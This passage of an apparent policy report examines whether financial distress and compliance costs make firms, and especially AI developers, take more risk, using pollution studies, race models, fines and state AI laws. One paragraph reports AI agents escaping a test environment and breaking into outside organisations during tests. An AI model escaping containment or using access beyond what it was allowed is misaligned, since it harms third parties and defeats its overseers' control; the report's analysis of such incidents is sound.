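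Firms were most likely to pollute just before they filed for bankruptcy, and much less likely to afterwards. Pollution was also more closely related to default risk in states where businesses considered the liability system more threatening. Risk-shifting predicts this pattern, because polluting is a larger gamble where the firm might have to pay heavily for it. There would be less reason to expect the pattern if firms were only short of cash. However, the measure of liability comes from a survey of companies' opinions, and the states may differ in other ways that affect both finances and pollution.

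Bellon and Boualam then built a model in which a firm can use clean equipment, which costs more to run, or dirty equipment, which may expose it to a large liability. They simulated an increase in firms' cost of raising money. Firms shrink, which reduces pollution, but they pollute more per unit of remaining assets. Total pollution can rise or fall, depending on how much the cost rises and on the firm's finances. A costly safety rule might have a similarly mixed effect, although the simulations concern the cost of finance rather than a rule that requires precautions.

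Firms that pollute more in distress do not necessarily also choose riskier investments. Gilje (2016), also studying oil and gas, classed exploratory drilling as risky and developing known fields as safe. He found that firms with more bank debt and stricter loan terms were more likely to shift towards safe projects. Lenders have good reason to discourage drilling that could lose their money, but less reason to prevent pollution if they will be paid before its victims.

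### Airlines, nuclear plants and workplaces

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Rose (1990) found that American airlines with lower operating margins had more accidents, according to Cohn and Deryugina, and Dionne and colleagues (1997) found a similar relationship. But Golbe (1986), cited by Ohlrogge, found no relationship between airlines' profits and their safety.

Profit is a poor measure of how close a firm is to failure. An airline with few debts can earn little for years without nearing bankruptcy, while a more profitable one may owe so much that a single bad season would bankrupt it. This may be one reason the results conflict.

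Feinstein (1989) used credit ratings, which track the risk of failure more closely, and found that American nuclear plants did not commit more safety violations as their ratings fell. Ohlrogge notes that the law required these plants to carry large amounts of insurance, and that the premiums reflected their risk, which could have discouraged them from neglecting safety. The finding therefore may not apply to weak firms without such insurance.

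Trout cites Filer and Golbe (2003) as evidence that firms with low operating margins have less safe workplaces. He accepts that fear of failure, limited budgets and difficulty borrowing could all produce this result. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found higher injury rates at firms with more debt. Injuries also rose after firms lost cash and fell after they gained it, which makes it less likely that firms with more debt had more injuries simply because they were in more dangerous trades. Nie and Zhao (2015) found that Chinese coal companies with more debt had more workplace deaths.

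Most of these studies suggest that financial trouble makes firms less safe, but they do not report what happened to weak firms when a safety rule changed.

### Cheating and inspections

Stranlund and Zhang (2008), in *Bankruptcy Risk and Imperfectly Enforced Emissions Taxes*, explain why a firm at risk of bankruptcy may cheat more than a secure one. In their model, a firm pays a tax on each tonne of pollution it reports. The regulator audits the firm with some probability and penalizes it for any tonnes it hid, and each extra hidden tonne adds more to the penalty than the last.

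A secure firm hides tonnes until hiding one more would add as much to its expected penalty as it saves in tax. If t is the tax per tonne, α is the chance of an audit, and f′ is the amount that the next hidden tonne adds to the penalty, the firm stops when αf′ = t. For example, if the tax is 10 and the chance of an audit is 20 per cent, it stops when the next tonne would add 50 to the penalty. If the first hidden tonne adds 5, the second 10, and so on, it hides 10 tonnes.

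A firm that may go bankrupt ignores what it would owe in bankruptcy. Let A be the probability that it survives if audited, and N the probability that it survives if not. It stops hiding tonnes when

αf′ = t × [α + (1 − α) × N/A].

Since the penalty makes survival less likely, N is larger than A, and the firm hides more than a secure firm would. If N is 80 per cent and A is 60 per cent, the firm stops hiding emissions when the next tonne would add about 63, so it hides between 12 and 13 tonnes. An insecure firm also emits more if it cheats, whereas a secure firm emits the same amount whether or not it reports honestly.

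Owners in the model have no future profits to protect, so it may exaggerate how much a real firm would cheat. Its main result compares secure and insecure firms under the same tax. This is a reason to expect weaker compliance from insecure firms, but it doesn't show that a higher tax would make them pollute more.

*The influence of financial status on the effectiveness of environmental enforcement* (Earnhart and Segerson, 2012) comes closer to testing whether pressure from regulators can backfire. Earnhart and Segerson studied wastewater from American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, and considered both the likelihood of inspection and the size of penalties. After accounting for firms' finances, they found that a greater likelihood of inspection could lead to worse environmental performance. Their theoretical model, in which firms may run out of cash or go bankrupt, produced the same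 result.

The finding that enforcement can backfire is the most direct support outside banking for the idea that tighter regulation can make some firms more dangerous. One possible reason is that a plant fined for past violations has less money to repair the equipment that caused them. But the finding does not show that enforcement usually backfires, and it concerns more frequent inspections rather than stricter rules. Regulators may also inspect most often where they already expect trouble, which makes it harder to tell whether the inspections caused the problems. Ohlrogge views inspections more favourably and argues that extra scrutiny of distressed firms would often be worth its cost.

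### When courts made lenders bear more of the cost

A 2008 court ruling is a better test of what happens when the law becomes stricter towards weak firms. Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code lets a firm reduce its debts and stay in business. Before the ruling, courts sometimes treated an order to clean up pollution as one of those debts. The firm could then escape the order, so taxpayers paid for the cleanup and lenders got more of the firm's assets.

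In July 2008, a federal court ordered the successor of Apex Oil, which had gone bankrupt in 1987, to clean up a site that the old company had contaminated. The government had sued under a waste law that allowed it to demand a clean-up but not money. The court therefore held that the obligation was not a debt that bankruptcy could remove, and the company lost its appeals.

Suppose a bankrupt firm has assets of 60, owes lenders 90, and has to clean up a site at a cost of 30. The lenders receive 60 if bankruptcy removes the clean-up order, but only 30 if the order survives, because the clean-up is paid for first. When clean-up orders survive bankruptcy, lenders to a weak firm therefore have a reason to prevent pollution before the firm fails, even if its owners have nothing left to lose.

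*Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,575 facilities belonging to 563 public companies between 2004 and 2012. The researchers looked for an effect at companies that both released more of the chemicals covered by the waste law than was typical in their industry and had a higher than typical risk of default.

After the ruling, these companies' bonds and shares lost value, their credit ratings fell, and they paid higher interest rates. Their facilities then did more to prevent pollution and released less of the covered chemicals. Heavy polluters with a low risk of default showed no such changes, and releases of chemicals outside the waste law stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the companies polluted less only because the financial crisis had reduced their production. In a separate study of the ruling,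 Ohlrogge found that lenders began to write loan terms that let them monitor borrowers' environmental performance more strictly, which suggests how they pressed companies to pollute less.

Although the ruling raised weak companies' costs, as a safety requirement would, their pollution fell. Higher interest payments may have led some of them to cut precautions, but the pressure to pollute less was stronger. However, Chen and colleagues counted a company as weak if its risk of default was above the median for its industry, so many of these companies may have been far from bankruptcy. The new liability also grew with the amount of pollution, so companies could owe less by being careful, which would not be true of a fixed audit fee.

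Pollution increased when liability law became more lenient. A 1996 law narrowed the circumstances in which secured lenders were liable for their borrowers' pollution, and Bellon (2021) found that pollution and violations then rose in the south-eastern states he studied. Akey and Appel (2021) found that environmental performance deteriorated after the Supreme Court made it harder to pursue parent companies for the pollution of insolvent subsidiaries. In both cases, weaker liability made firms less careful. This fits the theory of risk-shifting but is evidence against the idea that regulators could make weak firms safer by demanding less of them.

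Boomhower (2019) studied a new Texas requirement that imposed an upfront cost on oil and gas producers. They had to post a bond or buy insurance, priced according to their risk, to cover environmental costs if they went bankrupt. Ohlrogge reports that producers either improved their compliance or closed, and that firms with better environmental records took over the production of those that closed. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing weak producers rather than making them more careful.

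## Whether AI developers meet the conditions for risk-shifting

In the bank models, whether a requirement leads a firm to gamble depends on five conditions. Legislators can largely settle two of them when they write a rule: whether the firm owes the cost no matter how it behaves, and whether a regulator can stop the risky conduct. The size of the owners' stake, how much of the loss falls on other people, and how hard it is to raise new money all depend on the developer. These three conditions differ greatly between a company like OpenAI and a start-up that can afford only one model.

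### Losing money and running out of it

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). It is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, 2026). OpenAI is a private company, so most of these figures come from leaks.

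Most firms with such losses would soon close, but OpenAI keeps finding investors. It raised $122 billion in March. In November it raised another $11 billion, about one quarter's operating loss, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). New equity has therefore become scarcer and more expensive for OpenAI, as Blum's argument requires, but the company can still raise large amounts. OpenAI is a borderline case of a financially weak developer because its plans depend on new funding, which it will probably get.

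Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a much larger loss but is in a much stronger position. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of its financing agreements, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). These agreements were mainly notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable because the company did, and accountants count that increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, on revenue of about $17 billion.

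Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to prospectus figures cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then raised about $79.4 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and another $26 billion privately.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within a year. Most of its cloud contracts cannot be cancelled, so they work much like debt. Its annualized sales were $81 billion at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If sales halved, it would owe $70 billion, before paying its staff, in a year with about $40 billion in revenue. Anthropic could cover that gap for several years, but a developer with similar commitments and little cash could become financially weak within months.

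xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The group's AI business moved from an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to a profit of $431 million in the third, as onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026) reports. Much of its revenue came from renting computers to other developers, including Anthropic, so the profit says little about how Grok itself is doing. SpaceX had $51 billion in net cash at the end of September. It used up $10 billion in that quarter, and the stockbroker behind Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) expects it to need more within six months.

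The smaller developers publish much less about their finances. According to Trout, in mid-2025 the French company Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million and was worth about $6 billion. Cohere, in Canada, had revenue of about $100 million, and the American start-up Imbue had less than $10 million. All three may have grown a lot since. DeepSeek, in China, was reportedly close to raising $12 billion in October 2026.

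According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, training one leading model in late 2025 could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost was rising towards $1 billion. At $1 billion per model, a start-up with $1 billion can afford about one attempt. If the model disappoints customers, the start-up may be unable to fund another. Among AI developers, this kind most resembles an undercapitalised bank that cannot raise new equity.

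A rule can also weaken a developer by discouraging its investors, even before the developer spends anything on compliance. At a conference in the spring of 2026, a portfolio manager at Magnetar, an investment firm that finances data centres, named regulation and political pressure against data centres as risks to the AI boom, The Information reported. In November, fears of new obstacles to data centres after the American midterm elections were one reason investors had become more pessimistic during OpenAI's fundraising, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Those fears concerned building permits more than safety tests. But if investors reacted the same way to a safety law, a developer could lose far more in funding than it spent on audit fees.

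### Who could pay a $20 billion claim

Trout asked which developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of the harm AI might do. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups could not. He thought Anthropic might survive by raising more money, was unsure about OpenAI, and considered xAI financially safer than the other start-ups.

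His figures are from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. Its revenue is now about forty times as high. The test gives different results with newer figures.

| Developer | Money available, in billions of dollars | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 20.3 in cash and short-term investments | Only by using almost all of it |
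| Anthropic, June 2026 | 131.7 in cash and short-term investments | Yes, with 15 per cent of it |
| SpaceX, including xAI, September 2026 | 51 in net cash | Yes, but it would need new money sooner |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 133 raised during the year, with 45 likely to be used up | Probably |
| DeepSeek, October 2026 | 12 under negotiation | Probably not |
| Mistral, mid-2025 | Whole company worth about 6 | No |

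Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives the figure for December 2025. In six months, Anthropic went from having barely enough money to pay such a claim to being able to pay it comfortably. A developer's finances can evidently change faster than legislators can write a rule based on them, and they could worsen just as quickly.

Trout counted Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion, in xAI's favour. Musk might choose to spend some of it to save the company, but limited liability means that anyone xAI harmed could not claim it.

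A disaster that caused $1 trillion of harm would cost more than any large developer holds in cash, and probably more than the net assets of either Alphabet or Microsoft. Each developer is judgment-proof against a large enough accident, so rich and poor developers alike meet the condition that other people bear much of the loss. Trout notes that governments add to the problem because they cannot credibly promise to deny relief to victims or to let an industry they consider vital fail.

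Trout had argued earlier that developers' inability to pay was the main reason to expect them to take too little care. The result of his test surprised him, and he concluded that other distortions mattered at least as much. Developers are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results. One company's accident damages every company's reputation, but no company fully considers the harm to the others. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

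He supports this with a thought experiment. He thinks Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. This is a reasonable intuition, but it is not evidence. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit if governments made developers buy insurance. The company did not finance the research, and his change of mind removed what had been his main argument for insurance, though he later found others.

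### What the owners of a leading developer could lose

The owners' stake includes the company's future profits as well as what it could pay in damages. Investors value that stake at $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between care and haste, owners chose haste when the extra gain, g, exceeded Sq/(1 − q), where S is their stake and q is the chance of a ruinous accident. If q is 5 per cent, OpenAI's owners would choose haste only if they gained more than about $66 billion from it. A safety rule that cost them $1 billion would lower that threshold by only about $50 million.

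The same calculation is less reassuring for rarer accidents. When q is 0.5 per cent, rushing is profitable if it brings in more than about $6.3 billion, which a company of OpenAI's size might well expect from beating a rival to market. The rule would lower that threshold by only about $5 million. Leading developers may therefore risk rare but enormous accidents, but the cost of a safety requirement is very unlikely to be the deciding factor.

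The value that shareholders stand to lose also changes by far more than any audit would cost. During October and November 2026, investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, before it sold its shares at a price that implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. If compliance costs of a few million dollars could make such a company reckless, ordinary stock market movements would already have done so many times.

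For a start-up worth $200 million, by contrast, a $15 million audit bill would take a noticeable part of the owners' stake, as in the earlier example. But the requirement matters only if the start-up has a model that could do serious harm. Many companies with little money have models too weak to be very dangerous, although cheaper training and openly available models may change that.

### How developers differ from banks

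Unlike banks, AI developers have no insured deposits. Their money comes mainly from customers and from shareholders, who bear the first losses. Their suppliers also have a lot to lose. SpaceX expects Anthropic to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers SpaceX has promised are running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing, and together own more than a quarter of its shares. Such companies will watch a developer much more closely than insured depositors watch a bank. But like the lenders who discouraged oil firms from risky drilling, they mainly want to be paid, which may not make them careful about harm to outsiders.

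Venture investors also differ from a bank's owners because they expect most of their companies to fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups. If each follows a careful plan with an even chance of returning $20 million, the fund can expect to recover its $200 million. If each follows a bold plan with a one-in-twenty chance of returning $400 million, the fund can expect $400 million, although it should expect 19 of the 20 to fail. The fund would prefer the bold plan even if no law raised the companies' costs.

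This makes start-ups riskier than banks even without a safety requirement, but it also gives a requirement less room to increase their risk-taking, because compliance costs mainly push firms that would otherwise be careful into taking risks. A start-up that has already bet everything on one model cannot easily bet more. It could still cut its testing, and Trout argues that start-ups feel strong pressure to do so, because a company that misses its growth targets may lose its investors and have to close or sell itself.

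When a developer fails, much of what made it valuable survives. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so engineers can take their knowledge elsewhere. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign, and possibly join Microsoft, after the board removed Altman. Large technology companies may also buy start-ups that run short of money. Failure therefore does less harm to an AI engineer's career than to that of a bank's chief executive, who often never holds such a job again. This weakens one of the usual reasons for caution.

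The effect of a sale on safety is harder to predict. In Ohlrogge's study, the buyers of bankrupt firms' facilities had far fewer violations, and a large buyer might test a start-up's models properly. Trout expects some forced sales to make safety worse because the new owners would push for faster growth. An owner who hopes to sell also has a reason to avoid a scandal that would deter buyers.

A weak bank in the simulations could recover slowly by holding only Treasury bills, but a developer has no similarly safe option. If it stops training new models and relies on its existing ones, competitors will release better ones and customers will leave. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research. A struggling developer therefore has more reason to gamble than a struggling bank does.

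SpaceX is a partial exception. It owns enough data centres to earn a steady income by renting them out, regardless of how Grok performs. The data centres are closer to a safe asset, but few start-ups own anything similar.

### Falling behind in a race

Whatever its finances, a developer may also cut corners because a competitor is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), sets out a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to all teams.

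If every team knows how skilled the others are, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in skill over its nearest rival. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses caution of 0.4. If it chose 0.6 instead, the rival could expect 0.3 from losing, but could win with caution of just under 0.4 and expect almost 0.4. The rival would therefore overtake it. To be fully cautious, the leader would need a lead of 0.5.

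Teams in this model have no finances and cannot go bankrupt. A narrow lead is enough to make a team reckless, and giving every team more money would not help. A safety requirement also has a different effect. If a law made both teams choose caution of at least 0.6, the rival could not overtake a leader whose caution was below 0.8. The leader would therefore choose almost 0.8, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 60 to about 20 per cent. But a burden that fell only on the leader and did nothing for safety, such as paperwork, might halve its lead and so halve its caution from 0.4 to 0.2.

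In later models, the case for regulation depends on timing. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts model a race in which developers can move faster by ignoring precautions, at the risk of a setback. When a developer could win soon, those who ignore precautions tend to do better than those who take them, at society's expense. When the race is long, society gains from some risk-taking under some conditions, and a strict rule would then do harm.

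Competition can lead owners to take risks despite having a very large stake to lose, because being careful may also lose them that stake. Suppose OpenAI's owners believe that rushing carries a 5 per cent chance of ruin, that being careful carries a 10 per cent chance of losing their market to a faster rival, and that either would wipe out their $1,250 billion stake. On average, they would keep $1,187.5 billion by rushing and $1,125 billion by being careful, so they would do better to rush. If a rule slowed every competitor and cut the chance of losing the market by being careful to 2 per cent, being careful would be worth $1,225 billion and they would prefer it.

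People in the industry describe their situation in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that executives and researchers believe no company can safely slow the race on its own, and that they are asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. They have an interest in presenting their haste as unavoidable. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Axios quotes, points out that OpenAI has also worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

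Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is an example of competitive pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the new policy dropped this pledge, and that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches the model, in which caution depends on Δ. A shortage of money does not seem to explain the change, because Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew more than sixfold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026.

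When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to ensure its systems were safe. He added that the company's improved finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The theory of franchise value would predict this. But Amodei was addressing new investors, and thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

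Trout argues that for many start-ups the most pressing threat to survival is falling behind, so fear of bankruptcy adds to the pressure to race. A safety rule that covered every competitor might then reduce the pressure to race, while the cost of complying increased the fear of bankruptcy.

### Safety records of rich and poor developers

If financial weakness were the main cause of recklessness, poorer developers should have clearly worse safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai received D, and Alibaba D−.

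The top three were all well funded, which is consistent with the idea that funding improves safety. But Meta and Alibaba are among the richest companies graded, and they did no better than DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had far smaller budgets. If the eight grades had been assigned at random, those two poorer companies would both have missed the top three about 36 per cent of the time. The grades also depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a developer may score better by employing people to write safety documents. The institute is not a neutral observer either, since its co-founder Max Tegmark was among about 80 people who called Anthropic reckless on the eve of its flotation, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

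The most serious incidents disclosed in 2026 involved rich developers. In July, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's prospectus cites recent security incidents as an example of the unintended results autonomous AI can produce.

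These incidents show that well-funded developers can still be careless. They do not show that rich developers are more careless than poor ones, because only a few companies can build agents capable of such attacks, and a poorer company might not have noticed or disclosed one. The incidents also happened during testing, a precaution that a safety law would require. The companies ran their tests without adequate containment, rather than skipping them to save money. OpenAI then paused part of its development, and a company with only ten months of cash would have found such a pause much harder to afford.

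### What so few companies can show

No published study appears to have measured how an AI developer's conduct changed when a binding safety rule took effect. The rules are recent. New York's RAISE Act, for example, does not take effect until January 2027. As with banks and polluting firms, comparing rich developers with poor ones cannot show the effect of a rule.

The small number of companies is a deeper problem. Grades for eight developers and a handful of incidents are enough to reject the claim that only weak developers behave dangerously, but far too few to detect a modest effect of regulation on weak developers. In the example from the start of the report, a law raised the yearly chance of a seriously harmful release at weak developers from 10 to 12 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to observe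 about 3,800 weak developers for a year under the law and as many without it. With only ten in each group, the study would take about 380 years.

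## Compliance costs, fines and size thresholds

Two laws that require the same tests can have opposite effects on a weak developer if they impose different kinds of cost. The cost can be fixed, grow with revenue, or grow with the danger the developer creates. The table applies each kind to the weak firm from the earlier example. Its owners have a stake of $200 million. Skipping tests could gain them $10 million but would carry a 5 per cent chance of a ruinous accident. The charges in the table are invented, and its amounts are in millions of dollars.

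| Cost | Owed if careful | Owed if hasty | Average result if careful | Average result if hasty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15 | 15 | 185 | 185.25 | hasty |
| Grows with revenue | 3 | 3.5 | 197 | 196.2 | careful |
| Grows with danger | 15 | 20 | 185 | 180.5 | careful |

A firm with few customers pays little under a revenue-based cost, and it also loses a small part of the extra sales it gains by rushing. A careful firm pays as much under the danger-based cost as under the fixed one, but it stays careful because rushing would cost it another 5.

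However, revenue is a poor measure of financial strength. A charge of 3 per cent of revenue would have cost OpenAI $300 million in the third quarter of 2026 despite its heavy losses, while a start-up with $1 billion from investors and no customers would pay nothing.

Danger is harder to measure than revenue, so legislators have mostly set thresholds by the number of calculations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that no research shows that models above the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it was better at coding than many leading models of its time. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers may have an incentive to keep their models just under the threshold.

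A charge based on computing power would also be the same whether or not the developer tested its model, so once the model was trained, the charge would affect the decision to test in the same way as a fixed cost. A charge can discourage haste only if it depends on what the developer does.

### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with the frontier safety laws, which cover the most advanced models. The closest figures are for other AI rules. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the work involved. California officials had expected the state's rule on risk assessments to require 120 hours of work in the first year, but two of the chatbots gave estimates between 400 and 580 hours. At $200 an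 hour, 580 hours would cost $116,000.

AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used the same method to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. These figures are weak evidence because they are a chatbot's estimates rather than measured costs, and AEI warns that compliance estimates are unreliable.

A frontier safety law probably requires more specialised work than AB 1018, so suppose it costs $6 million a year, ten times the upper estimate for that bill. OpenAI spends that much in about 70 minutes at its 2026 rate of cash burn. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, it would be 1.2 per cent of revenue. Costs of this size are very unlikely to change how either company behaves.

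Compliance costs could change the behaviour of a start-up that spends $10 million a month. The law would add 5 per cent to its costs, or $6 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that expense, continued indefinitely, has a present value of $60 million. If the owners bore all of it, a $200 million stake would fall to $140 million, well below the $190 million at which they start to prefer to rush.

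Few start-ups with so little money can train a frontier model. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of California's law, cites experts who estimate that one training run at the 10²⁶ threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. A start-up that can pay for such a run can probably afford $6 million, but the run may leave it with little money.

The extra cost of a new law is also smaller than the full cost of complying with it. New York's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, documents that describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York and California require identical frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer that complies in one state has therefore done most of the work needed to comply in the other.

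Illinois will require an annual audit, a new expense whose size is unknown. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that neither expected the audits to strain its finances.

### How large a fine has to be

Only hasty firms risk a fine for skipping tests. After the weak firm has paid the fixed cost of 15, its owners have a stake of 185, and haste is slightly better for them than care. If the fine is 5 and the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a hasty release, the owners can expect to lose 1 to the fine when no accident happens. Their average result from haste falls to 0.95 × (185 + 10 − 1), or 184.3, which is less than the 185 they keep with care, so they choose care.

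In general, a fine of F makes the owners careful when

F > [g − Sq/(1 − q)]/d.

Here d is the chance of detection and, as before, S is the stake, g is the gain from haste and q is the chance of a ruinous accident. The part in square brackets is the gain from haste that remains after allowing for the risk of losing the stake. Owners with a smaller stake have less to lose in an accident, so a larger fine is needed to deter them from haste.

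| Owners' stake | Smallest fine that makes them careful | What they have if haste succeeds, before any fine |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 1.3 | 195 |
| 100 | 23.7 | 110 |
| 50 | 36.8 | 60 |
| 20 | 44.7 | 30 |

Deterring the firm with a stake of 100 takes a fine of about 24. In the last row, the necessary fine exceeds the owners' entire stake of 30, which is the most they can lose under limited liability. At this rate of detection, no fine can deter owners whose stake is below about 32. Deterring the weakest firms therefore takes the largest fines, which they are the least able to pay. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, with a regulator in place of the victims.

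Better detection helps more than a larger fine in these cases. If the regulator caught half of all hasty releases, a fine of 18 would deter owners with a stake of 20, and they could pay it. New York seems to be investing in detection. Its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state also launched a university centre to evaluate advanced AI systems, with $55 million in donations and capital. If such a centre finds faults without charging developers, it improves safety and leaves the owners' stake intact.

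A fine can still deter a developer that is short of cash. If the owners' stake is worth 100 but the company has only 15 in cash, it can't pay a fine of 24 from its own funds. The owners lose 24 if investors supply the other 9, and 100 if nobody does and the company closes. The fine deters less if the developer expects the regulator to reduce it rather than bankrupt the company.

Paying the fine can also make a firm more likely to offend again. A firm that starts with 100, gains 10 by rushing and pays a fine of 24 is left with 86, and a fine of 27 would then be needed to deter it from rushing again.

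Fines deter haste better than the owners' stake does when accidents are rare. In the earlier example of a rarer but larger disaster, even owners with a stake of 1,000 chose haste. A fine of 25 would make them careful, because it applies whenever they skip the tests, even if no accident follows.

A fairly small fine can also cancel the harmful effect of a compliance cost. The fixed cost of 15 made firms with stakes between 190 and 205 hasty. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, a fine of about 4 would keep all of them careful. Enforcing a rule can therefore remove much of the danger that it will push careful firms into gambling, even though a fine of 4 would make few of the already hasty firms careful.

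### The laws and whom they exempt

The European Union and several American states now have frontier safety laws. This was their position in late November 2026.

| Law | In force | Who escapes the main duties | Maximum penalty | Would a weak developer feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | No exemption for low revenue | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
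| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less | $1 million per violation | Barely |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Barely |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Only if its revenue exceeds $500 million |

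The AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU and places heavier duties on the most powerful models. Under its timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For Mistral in mid-2025, that would have been more than half a year's revenue. The maximum is therefore largest relative to revenue for the smallest companies, as the fine calculation implies it should be, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate and may impose much less.

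The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Connecticut uses the same two thresholds in a new law that protects whistleblowers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Complying should cost very little. But the Act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a small developer that ignored these duties would not face the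 $1 million penalty.

Illinois limits its penalties in the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* allows them when a large developer fails to commission an audit, publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. It also makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, as New York does. The audit rule applies to a company 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

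The state penalties are small compared with the possible gains from haste. In the worked example, with 20 per cent detection, a fine of $1 million lowers the stake below which owners choose haste from 190 to 186, and a fine of $3 million lowers it to 179. California legislators cut the maximum fine in their bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A $10 million fine would have lowered the threshold to 152. The EU's €15 million fine would lower it to roughly 130.

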